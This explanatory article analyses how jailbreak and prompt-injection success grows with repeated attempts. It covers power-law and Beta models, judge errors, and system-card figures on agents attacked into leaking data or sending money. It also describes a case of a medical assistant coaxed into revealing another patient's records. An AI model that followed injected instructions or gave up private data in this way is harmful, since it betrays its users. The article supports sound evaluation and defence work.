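An attacker may also practise on a downloaded model and then try a successful jailbreak on a commercial service. If it works there too, most of the failed attempts will have been on the downloaded model, where the provider could not see them.

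### When one answer is enough

One harmful answer is seldom enough to complete an attack. According to Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, the anthrax letters of 2001 are the only bioterrorist attack to have killed anyone since the 1980s. The article cites the gap between written protocols and real laboratory work as a limit on how much AI can help someone build a biological weapon.

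A project may also require many answers. If an attacker needs ten different answers and must obtain each separately with the same *p* and *c*, the chance of getting all ten is *S*^10. With *p* at 1%, this is 39% when *c* is 0.1%, and about 0.1% when *c* is 1%. When *c* is zero, the chance is still 100%, and the other nine answers only take more time. A jailbreak that works on any request would also remove most of the protection, because an attacker who found one could use it for all ten.

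Time limits can protect the defender. Lohn points out that attackers may need to succeed before a deadline, such as the end of a crisis, and that defenders can slow them down with measures such as lockouts after too many wrong passwords. If *p* is 1% and the attacker has time for only 20 tries, the chance of at least one success is 18%, even with no risk of capture. An intruder who wants to stay inside a network may also have to break in again each time the defender removes them.

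For other harms, one success is enough. When Grok publicly posted a sexualised picture of a real person without their consent, that one picture harmed them. Likewise, if one of the 6,000 emails to Irarrázaval's assistant had extracted its secrets, they would have been exposed even if the other 5,999 had been blocked.

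## Repeated attempts in jailbreak experiments

The formulas so far assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. Since 2024, researchers have measured the effect of repeated attempts by sending a model the same harmful requests hundreds or thousands of times. A typical experiment uses a fixed list of 50 to 400 requests. The main result is ASR@k, here the share of requests that draw at least one harmful answer within *k* attempts. Researchers can keep trying after a refusal without being banned, so the chance of capture in these experiments is zero.

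The 2024 experiment that started this work found that success keeps rising with the number of attempts, in most cases along a simple and predictable curve, according to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*

An attack success rate means little without *k*, the number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt, which has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. It argues that comparing this result with another attack's one-attempt rate is like comparing two-year survival in one group of patients with three-year survival in another. Some developers avoid the problem by reporting success rates at several values of *k*, as Anthropic does for attacks on its agents.

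### Easy requests go first

The share of requests on a list that succeed at least once in *k* attempts rises more slowly than 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the average chance of success per attempt, because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half the requests have a 20% chance of success per attempt and the other half have a 0.1% chance, for an average of about 10%.

| Attempts per request | Easy half answered | Hard half answered | Whole list answered | If every request had the average chance |
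|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 89% | 1% | 45% | 65% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

The first ten attempts get answers to most of the easy requests. Nine in ten of the requests still unanswered are hard, so the average chance of success per attempt has dropped from 10% to 2%, even though the model has not become any safer.

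This happens with any mixture. For a given average *p* and more than one attempt, differences between requests lower ASR@k. Someone who puts the average single-attempt success rate into the formula will therefore overestimate how many of the requests a persistent attacker can get answered.

### How exponential curves average into a power law

If each attempt at a request has probability *p* of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting none in *k* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*k*. This chance falls exponentially because each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − *p*. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this pattern for individual requests, using data from 159 harmful requests put to Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and a Llama model. They found the same pattern when weaker models repeatedly attempted 128 mathematics problems.

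Averaged over the list, however, the failures mostly followed a power law. The share of requests still unanswered after *k* attempts was roughly

*a* × *k*^(−*b*),

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the list. (They worked with the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is nearly the same as the unanswered share once most requests have been answered.)

A power law falls much more slowly. Suppose 10% of requests are still unanswered. If every request had the same *p*, doubling the number of attempts would reduce the share to 1%. Under a power law with *b* = 0.4, the share would fall only to 7.6%.

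This happens because, after *k* attempts, the unanswered requests are mostly those with *p* below about 1/*k*. After 1,000 attempts, for example, few requests with a 1% chance remain unanswered, but most of those with a chance of one in 10,000 do. The later part of the curve depends on how many requests have a very small *p*. If the share of requests with *p* below some small value *x* is proportional to *x*^*b*, the unanswered share falls in proportion to *k*^(−*b*). Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and show that, under mild conditions, the converse also holds, so if the unanswered share follows a power law, the share of requests with *p* below a small *x* does too.

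Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was the one exception to the power law. It gave a harmful answer to every request within the permitted number of attempts. It had no tail of very hard requests, and its success curve rose faster than any power law.

The tail is also the hardest part to measure. A request with a one-in-10,000 chance of success and one with a one-in-a-million chance will both almost certainly show no successes in 100 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues count how many requests show no success and fit the whole distribution to that count, without estimating *p* for each request. On simulated data where the true exponent *b* was known, their estimates of *b* had about a tenth of the error of the usual method, which fits a line to the success curve.

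### The Beta model

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this explanation into a forecasting formula. They assume that the requests' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape, and its average is α/(α + β). The smaller α is, the more requests have a probability close to zero.

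Averaging (1 − *p*)^*N* over this distribution gives, for large *N*,

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × *N*^(−α).

*N* is the number of attempts, called *k* above, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula is again a power law with exponent α.

In one of their simulations, Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4. The average success probability is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%. Γ(4.4) is about 10.14 and Γ(4) is 6, so the factor in brackets is 1.69. At *N* = 100, *N*^(−0.4) is 0.158, and the unanswered share is 1.69 × 0.158, or 27%.

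| Attempts per request | Requests answered, Beta model | If every request had the average chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | practically 100% |

(The first two rows use the exact version of the formula, since the approximation is poor for so few attempts.)

Each tenfold increase in attempts leaves 40% of the unanswered requests still unanswered. To get answers to 95% of the requests, an attacker would need about 6,600 attempts per request, compared with 32 if every request had the average chance of being answered.

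Across twelve combinations of attack method, model and grader, Feng and colleagues found values of α from 0.15 to 1.44. At the lowest value, 71% of the requests still unanswered remain so after a tenfold increase in attempts, compared with less than 4% at the highest. They stress that α and β are specific to a list of requests and an attack and are not constants of the model, so a different list would need a new fit.

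### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

To test the formula, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests for each combination, which gave them a reliable value of ASR@1000. They then tried to predict that value from only 100 randomly chosen attempts per request, using the fitted α to extrapolate from the success rate observed at 100 attempts.

The predictions were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method. That method applied 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* to each request's observed success rate, *p*, in the 100 attempts and averaged the results.

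The simpler method allows for differences between requests, but it gives any request with no observed successes a *p* of zero and predicts that it will never get an answer. A request with a true *p* of 0.3% has a 74% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts, but a 95% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. As a result, the simpler method predicted too little success in eleven of the twelve combinations. In the twelfth, the true and predicted rates were both 100%. Using a single average causes the opposite error, predicting too much success.

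The Beta distribution is only an approximation. It passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the twelve combinations. The other three were borderline or had too many requests that almost never or almost always got an answer. The forecasts were still fairly accurate for those three.

The experiment also showed that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, the fitted distributions imply single-attempt success rates of about 15% for one attack method and 27% for another. The weaker method had overtaken the other by the fifteenth attempt, and by 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the other. The method with the higher single-attempt rate had a lower α (0.16, compared with 0.37). It worked very well on some requests and hardly at all on many others, so further attempts helped less.

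Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar reversal between two other methods. One trailed by 32 points, then led by 50 after the researchers changed how many answers each method could collect, although they also changed how one of the methods searched. A developer who tests each attack only once may therefore prepare for the wrong attack.

### One request or a new one each time

Differences between requests do not always matter. Feng and colleagues distinguish two cases for a stream of harmful requests.

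If every attempt uses a new, randomly drawn request, as when many unrelated people each ask for something different, the simple formula is exactly right with the average success rate as *p*. It doesn't matter how success rates are distributed across requests. That distribution does matter when one attacker keeps trying the same request, because if the request is hard, each attempt is unlikely to succeed.

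With α = 0.4 and β = 4, making one attempt at each of 20 random requests gives an 85% chance of at least one success, while making 20 attempts at a single random request gives a 52% chance. With 100 attempts, the chances are 99.99% and 73%.

Differences between requests affect how many attackers succeed. Suppose 1,000 attackers each want the answer to one randomly drawn request and make 100 attempts. The expected number of harmful answers is about 9,100 with or without differences between requests. If every request had the average chance of success, practically all 1,000 attackers would get their answer, about nine times each on average. Under the Beta model, about 730 would get it, some of them dozens of times, and about 270 would get nothing.

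Bans also stop more attackers when some requests are harder than others. If each failed attempt carries a 1% chance of a permanent ban and every request has the average 9.1% chance of success, an attacker eventually succeeds 91% of the time. Under the Beta model, that falls to about 65%, because attackers with hard requests fail many more times.

Real attackers fall somewhere between the two cases. A fraudster who would be content with any workable scheme can drop a request that keeps failing and try another. Someone who lacks one particular piece of information can't, except by asking for it in a different way. (Anthropic's forecasts of rare outputs deal with many different queries.)

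Attackers can also improve their chances by varying an attack between attempts. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tried 36 variants of one attack method once each on 100 harmful requests. On the model Mistral-7B, the best variant succeeded on 81% of requests and the worst on none, but every request got a harmful answer with at least one variant. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best variant succeeded on 17% of requests, and 43% got a harmful answer with at least one variant.

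Attempts of this kind are clearly not repeated draws at a fixed rate. The average variant succeeded on only 2.7% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B. If every attempt had that chance of success, 36 attempts would have answered 63% of the requests, well above the actual 43%. However, the 17% figure comes from one attempt per request and the 43% figure from 36. Simply repeating the best variant might have produced some of the same gain, but the researchers did not test this.

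### The dispute over the curve

Nobody has established that the power law holds at very large numbers of attempts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that stronger attacks on weaker models can make success rise exponentially. They attribute the difference to the hardest requests. The unanswered share falls as a power law if some requests have a *p* arbitrarily close to zero. If even the hardest request has a minimum chance of success, *m*, this share eventually shrinks by at least that fraction with every attempt, and the formula gains a factor of (1 − *m*)^*k*.

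When one small Llama model was attacked, every harmful request appeared to have at least about a 10% chance of being answered on each attempt. At that rate, fewer than three requests in 100,000 would remain unanswered after 100 attempts. A stronger GPT model still followed the power law under attack.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the power law and this explanation of the exponential rise. Biroli put 400 harmful requests to small downloadable models, with up to 10,000 attempts per request on two of the models. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after somewhere between 100 and 1,000, whereas a power law would keep it constant. Doubling the attempts gets answers to 7% of the requests still unanswered when the exponent is 0.1, and to 75% when it is 2.

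Biroli's alternative to the Beta distribution is close to a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of *p* follows a bell curve. It has fewer extremely hard requests than a distribution with a power-law tail, so the exponent keeps rising slowly.

Biroli explains the switch to exponential growth by the size of the dataset. The results for a list of 400 requests are an average of 400 exponential curves. After enough attempts, only the hardest request on the list has much chance of remaining unanswered, so the average follows that request's curve. Biroli checked this by recalculating the results for smaller random subsets of the list. Each subset's average followed the slowly bending curve until its own hardest request dominated the average, which happened later for larger subsets.

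This is good evidence that a short list can produce an exponential ending by itself, but it doesn't show that Halder and colleagues' result has the same cause. They used attacks refined step by step, which Biroli writes that the model does not describe.

The dispute matters most for long extrapolations. Biroli used data from up to 100 attempts to predict the unanswered share at up to 10,000 attempts, and compared the predictions with those of the Beta model and a simple power law. Under three ways of grading the answers, Biroli's predictions were typically within about 25% of the true share. The Beta model's were off by a factor of 1.3 to 2, and the power law's by a factor of up to 20. On the smaller of the two AI models, however, Biroli's curve and the Beta model were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts.

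Extrapolating from 100 attempts to 1,000, as Feng and colleagues did, therefore seems reasonably safe with either distribution, but extrapolating to 10,000 or more does not. If the exponent rises, a forecast with a fixed exponent will overestimate how many requests remain unanswered and make the model look safer than it is. Feng and colleagues report that their remaining errors were more often underestimates of attack success, which is what a rising exponent would produce.

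An exponential ending also should not be extended to other requests, because someone could make a harder request than any on a list of 400. Some requests might never succeed. Feng and colleagues allow for this by including a share of requests with *p* equal to zero, which puts a ceiling on the curve. If a fifth of requests were like this, ASR@N would never pass 80%. With stricter grading, up to 43 of Biroli's 400 requests never drew a harmful answer, but 10,000 failures are too few to tell a chance of zero from one in 50,000.

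Biroli also concludes that when two models' requests are typically equally hard to jailbreak, the model whose requests vary more in difficulty is weaker against a few attempts but stronger against very many, because a few of its requests are extremely hard. This variation helps defenders only if the hardest requests are also the most dangerous, and the experiments did not measure danger.

All of these results come from a limited range of models. Biroli used models with three to nine billion parameters, and Feng and colleagues left out the most expensive frontier models because of cost. The curves may have the same general shape for better-defended systems, but there is no reason to expect the same percentages.

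### Errors in judging accumulate too

Nobody can read millions of answers, so these experiments use automated graders called judges, which are usually AI models. A judge sometimes flags a useless answer as harmful. These false positives directly inflate the attack success rate, so *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares six judges, reports them separately.

With repeated attempts, the inflation grows. If the judge wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless answers and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *k* attempts is

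1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

This is the formula for the attacker's success with *f* in place of *p*. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with an error rate of 1%, 39.5% of requests would count as successes after 50 attempts, even if the model had never given a useful harmful answer. The figure rises to 63% after 100 attempts and practically 100% after 1,000.

The error rate must therefore be small compared with *p*, which is hard to achieve when *p* is tiny. Suppose the true *p* is 0.1%, and a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. After 100 attempts, the true success rate is about 10%, but the measured rate is about 67%.

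These calculations probably overstate the effect, because a judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge that misclassifies one answer to a request may well misclassify similar answers to it and make no errors on other requests. False successes would then be concentrated on fewer requests, just as true successes are concentrated on the easy ones.

When Nguyen and colleagues put 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each, the success rate depended on how the researchers judged the answers. It was 100% when they counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success, 80% when they used a trained classifier, and 50% when they used the stricter AI judge. One of the researchers also looked through the answers informally and judged that about 42% of the requests had received a harmful one. Some of the answers behind the higher figures were incoherent text that happened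 to contain words from the request.

Even so, the increase with repetition looks real. When the researchers made each request only once, none of the three methods succeeded. By the rule of three, zero successes in 50 attempts is consistent with a success rate of up to 6% per attempt, which is more than enough to produce the later results.

Biroli compared two judges on the same answers. One flagged 4.4% of them as unsafe and the other 0.3%. A person who could not see the judges' verdicts checked 500 answers and found that only 14% of those flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the second. Biroli's curve fitted both judges' results, but the success rates depended on the judge.

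Feng and colleagues' forecasts had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, but this was measured against a judge's verdicts, which may differ from the true number of harmful answers. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, ASR@1000 was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with another, a gap almost six times the average forecasting error.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judging errors can change which attack looks best. In one comparison, an attack that relied on many attempts had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after correction for the share of the judge's flags that were right. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

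Several flagged answers to the same request are stronger evidence than one that the model really provided something harmful. If 14% of the judge's flags are right and its errors are independent, one flagged answer has a 14% chance of being harmful, while twenty give a 95% chance that at least one is. If 79% of flags are right, two flagged answers are enough for a 96% chance. Extra flags add much less if the judge keeps making the same mistake on a request.

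Judges also miss harmful answers. In Biroli's check, about 3% of the answers that both judges passed were harmful, with an uncertainty range of 1% to 9%. Since the judges passed more than 95% of all answers, they probably missed more harmful answers than they caught.

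## How Anthropic reports attacks on its agents, and what each unit of measurement hides

The experiments on repeated jailbreaks mostly used small or inexpensive models. For the strongest commercial systems, the most detailed public figures on repeated attempts are for prompt injection, the attack that volunteers tried on Irarrázaval's email assistant. In a successful prompt injection, an AI agent follows instructions hidden in an email, web page or other material as if its user had given them.

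The figures come from system cards, the technical reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's cards give the attack success rate for a single attempt alongside the rate for 10, 15, 100 or 200 attempts, often with and without extra safeguards. In Anthropic's browser tests, a program rather than an AI judge checks whether the attack worked.

In these tests, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. The attacker doesn't need an account with the provider, so the provider may have none to ban. The attacker also doesn't have to choose a victim. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic points out that the same email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. Most of these tests count one attack tried once on one task as an attempt, so one success in the laboratory could correspond to one victim or thousands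 outside it.

### From one attempt to two hundred

Fable 5.1 did best on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The benchmark has 37 scenarios in which an attacker tries to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. Gray Swan collected the attacks in public competitions and kept 1,804 that had worked well across several models. Single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 1.0%.

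In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic used an earlier version of the benchmark, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%, so one attempt against it was more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5.

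Older cards used other tests. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat reports attacks on an agent that operated a computer through its graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. For an earlier Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63% within 100.

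The last column below shows what the simple formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, predicts from the single-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts (*k*) | Measured success within *k* | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan, September 2026 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan, July 2026 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan, July 2026 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
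| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan, July 2026 | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |

Only rows from the same test are comparable. The formula predicts too much success in every row because scenarios differ in difficulty, just as harmful requests do. For Opus 4.5, its prediction is close at 10 attempts but far too high at 100. A Beta model, which allows for differences in difficulty, comes closer. Fitted to Opus 4.5's rates at one and 10 attempts, it would predict about 85% at 100, compared with the measured 63%. More of the scenarios must have been almost impossible to break than the model predicts.

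For the newest models, rounding matters as much as the choice of formula. Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25% before rounding, so the predicted rate for 15 attempts is between 2.2% and 3.7%.

The newer benchmark's results stop at 15 attempts, so they don't directly show the success rate within 100. But if an attacker keeps drawing from the same set of attacks, the success rate can't grow faster than the number of attempts. Fable 5.1's 1.0% success rate within 15 attempts therefore implies a rate of less than about 7% within 100. An attacker who learns from failures could exceed that limit.

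The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 is imprecise because it appears to come from only 14 scenarios. Anthropic's computer-use test has 14 scenarios in later system cards, and 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 out of 14. If the earlier test also had 14 scenarios and they were a random sample of tasks, the 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 14 would run from about 52% to 92%.

A combined rate for all agents can also hide a weak spot. Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts combines 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use, where an agent calls other software directly. The 4.1% is the relevant figure for a company that wants an agent to operate a graphical interface. The contrast was greater for Opus 4.6, which resisted every attack in a coding test with up to 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat.

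### When the rate changes and the model does not

The success rate of attacks on Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in the July card to 4.8% in the September card, and the single-attempt rate doubled to 0.4%. Between the two cards, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reported. It also started to include fallbacks, in which a classifier (a program that screens requests) passes a request to an older model when it detects a possible cyber or biological danger. Anthropic found that fallbacks made little difference to the Fable models' results on this benchmark, so the new attacks probably account for most of the increase.

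The choice of which models to compare also affects the rates. Attackers in Gray Swan's competitions tailor their attacks to the models they target, which makes those models look weaker than models they never saw. Anthropic now reports only models that were not targets in the competitions. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means the reported models are tested with attacks designed for other models.

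The September card also corrects a labelling error in the coding and computer-use tests. Gray Swan had labelled some runs "without thinking", meaning that the model answered without first reasoning at length, when those runs had allowed thinking. The error did not affect the grading of individual attacks. It makes comparisons of the two settings in earlier cards unreliable for the Claude 5 models, but the July figures in the table above all come from runs with thinking.

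For Opus 4.5, Anthropic used the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which it later retired because its models had reached or nearly reached the best possible score. Anthropic chose the newer benchmark partly because it shows clearer differences after only a few attempts. Those differences are useful for comparing models, but less useful for estimating what a patient attacker could do with hundreds of tries.

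### Attempts and scenarios

Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through practice. In the coding test, Shade makes 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic gives both the share of the 8,000 attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios with at least one success.

In the July card, 0.56% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking, all of them in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one success. Successes were even more concentrated in the computer-use test, where Opus 5's 0.54% corresponds to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Shade's success rate was therefore about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13.

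When a developer adds a safeguard, one measure can improve while the other worsens. For another model, Mythos 5, Anthropic ran the coding test with and without probes, which check material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. With the probes, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Differences this small may be noise, but a developer who published only one measure could report either a slight improvement or a deterioration, depending on which one they chose.

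Both measures also depend on the attacker. For the September card, Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. The results below are for models with thinking turned on.

| Model | Earlier attacker: attempts | Earlier attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker, with probes: attempts | Stronger attacker, with probes: scenarios |
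|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much worse against the stronger one. A per-attempt rate therefore always depends on the attacker as well as the model.

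With the stronger attacker, the number of broken scenarios also stops being informative. Probes cut successful attempts against Opus 5 by four-fifths, but all 40 scenarios still had at least one success. An attacker who really gets 200 tries would gain access with or without probes, but probes would make an attacker who gets only one try much less likely to succeed.

Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model, because Shade practises on the same scenarios that it later attacks. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and each attempt makes detection more likely. These are fair reasons not to read 56.87% as a forecast. But the assumption is more realistic for a popular product that works the same way for everyone, because an attacker may be able to practise on it first.

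The name of the model can also mislead, as the Fable 5.1 figures show. In the test with the earlier attacker, a classifier diverted requests to Opus 4.8, which gave 95% of the valid responses. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, which by the rule of three is consistent with a rate of up to 0.8%. A rate for Fable 5.1 alone would understate the risk to users, because the fallback model can also answer their requests.

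### Zero successes in the browser

For agents that use a web browser, Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 scenarios on Opus 5 in auto mode, a setting that combines the probes with a classifier that can block dangerous actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called the model nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. Without the probes and classifier, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, with successes in 11 of the 129 scenarios.

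Each scenario allowed ten attempts, so there were 1,290 in total. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.23% per attempt, or 2.3% per scenario. The larger bound is safer because ten attempts at the same scenario are unlikely to be independent.

Someone who uses Claude Cowork, the product in the test, with auto mode off has a level of protection somewhere between Anthropic's two configurations, because Cowork always runs the probes. Anthropic says it developed the attacks in the September version of the test against an older model, Opus 4.7, and reused them on newer ones. Zero successes with those attacks are weak evidence of how well a newer model and its safeguards would resist attacks designed for them.

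### The public competitions

People, as well as programs, have made very large numbers of attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public challenge in which participants competed for money to make agents break their rules. In one example, a user took several messages to talk a medical assistant into looking up and revealing another patient's records. The attacker in this case was the user, so the challenge covered more than hidden instructions from third parties.

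On the ART benchmark, from Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 63% within 100 attempts. That was a good result at the time. The Decoder reports rates as high as 92% for competing models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

The newer benchmark grew out of another competition, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* Participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of them (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant.

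Competitors revise their attacks after each failure, so many failed attempts were probably steps towards a successful one. Those failures still lower the per-attempt success rate, which makes the model look safer. If a competitor fails 49 times while refining an attack and succeeds on the fiftieth attempt, the rate is 2%, but the finished attack may work almost every time.

### What other developers publish

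A comparison by VentureBeat found large differences in what four developers publish about prompt injection.

| Developer and models | Test | Kinds of agent tested | Rates for repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | ART, Shade and an internal browser test | Tool use, coding, computer use and browser | Yes, up to 200 attempts |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Internal test with known attacks | Connectors, which link the model to outside services | No, a single score |
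| Google, Gemini 3 series | None published | None published | No |
| Meta, Llama | AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks | Agents doing those tasks | No |

The comparison covers only published documents. Where a cell is empty, the developer may have run tests, but customers can't calculate a persistent attacker's chance of success from those documents. OpenAI's single score for known attacks doesn't show how quickly attackers' success rate would rise with more tries or new attacks.

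Anthropic's cards partly fill the gap by including competitors. The best model from another developer was Meta's Muse Spark in July, at 16.5% within 15 attempts, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash in September, at 9.2%. These rankings call for some caution because Anthropic chose which results to publish and tested its own models under conditions it knew. It tested the others through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards. Still, Gray Swan ran the September evaluation and built the benchmark with British and American government institutes, so this is better evidence than a developer's internal test.

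Anthropic doesn't always report results for repeated attempts either. In a post about its browser agent, it gives a single attack success rate for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards: 1.4% against an attacker that tries and combines many known techniques. The 63% on ART is for the same model, but with different safeguards, tasks and numbers of attempts.

### One deployment in several units

A hypothetical chatbot service shows how much the choice of unit matters. Suppose it receives one billion queries in a month, including 100,000 harmful requests. It refuses 99% of the harmful requests and gives useful answers to the other 1,000.

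Suppose the harmful requests come from 2,000 people. Twenty of them send half the requests, or 2,500 each, and the other 1,980 send about 25 each. Each of the twenty spreads their requests evenly over 50 accounts, while everyone else has one account. Each conversation contains five harmful requests. If all attempts are independent, the results are as follows.

| Unit | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
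| Query | 1,000 of 1 billion | 0.0001% |
| Harmful request | 1,000 of 100,000 | 1% |
| Conversation with harmful requests | about 980 of 20,000 | 4.9% |
| Budget of 100 attempts | at least one success | 63% |
| Account that sends harmful requests | about 840 of 2,980 | 28% |
| Actor who sends harmful requests | about 464 of 2,000 | 23% |
| One of the twenty persistent actors | 20 of 20 | practically 100% |

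The service is safe for 99.9999% of queries, but nearly a quarter of the people who seek harmful help get it. Those twenty people each get about 25 useful answers.

Now suppose one thing changes. Ordinary traffic might double, the success rate per harmful request might halve, or the provider might permanently stop every person after 25 harmful attempts.

| Change | Per query | Per harmful request | Per actor | Successful persistent actors |
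|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001% | 1% | 23% | 20 of 20 |
| Ordinary traffic doubles | 0.00005% | 1% | 23% | 20 of 20 |
| Success rate per request halves | 0.00005% | 0.5% | 13% | 20 of 20 |
| Everyone stopped after 25 attempts | 0.00005% | 1% | 22% | about 4 of 20 |

All three changes halve the failure rate per query, but doubling ordinary traffic protects nobody. Halving the success rate per request stops about 200 casual users but none of the twenty persistent ones. The limit of 25 attempts stops most of the persistent users and has very little effect on the casual ones, but it leaves the rate per harmful request unchanged. Even the rate per actor hardly changes, because the twenty make up only 1% of the actors.

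If requests differed in difficulty, some of the twenty could fail even after 2,500 attempts.

### Which unit for which decision

Engineers can estimate workload by multiplying the failure rate per query by next month's traffic, which gives the number of failures to expect if the mix of requests stays the same. They need the failure rate per harmful request to judge safeguards, because ordinary traffic doesn't dilute it. They can measure that rate on a fixed set of test requests to see whether a new model or filter is better than the old one.

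A conversation is the better unit when people lead a model towards a harmful answer step by step. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, responded harmlessly to 99.67% of single harmful requests about elections. In longer conversations, where a simulated user applied increasing pressure, it responded appropriately only 90% of the time. The tests use different scenarios and standards, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But with a failure rate of 0.33% per request, it would take about 32 independent requests to reach a 10% chance of failure, so repetition alone probably doesn't explain the gap. A rate per conversation doesn't show how long the conversations were or whether the same person started another one.

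The rate within a budget of attempts helps a provider decide how many failed attempts to allow before it blocks someone. A company can also use it to decide whether an agent should be able to send money or delete files without a person's approval. But someone has to choose the budget, and a rate within 15 attempts understates the risk from an attacker who gets 200 and overstates it for one who is caught on the third.

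Providers ban accounts, so they need rates per account to set and check their enforcement rules. In the invented service, each of the persistent actors' accounts sends only 50 harmful requests, twice as many as a casual user's. The account data doesn't show that one person made 2,500 attempts. A rate per actor would show this, but calculating it requires linking accounts to people, which is difficult. An average over all actors also hides the most persistent ones, so it should be reported with a breakdown by number of attempts.

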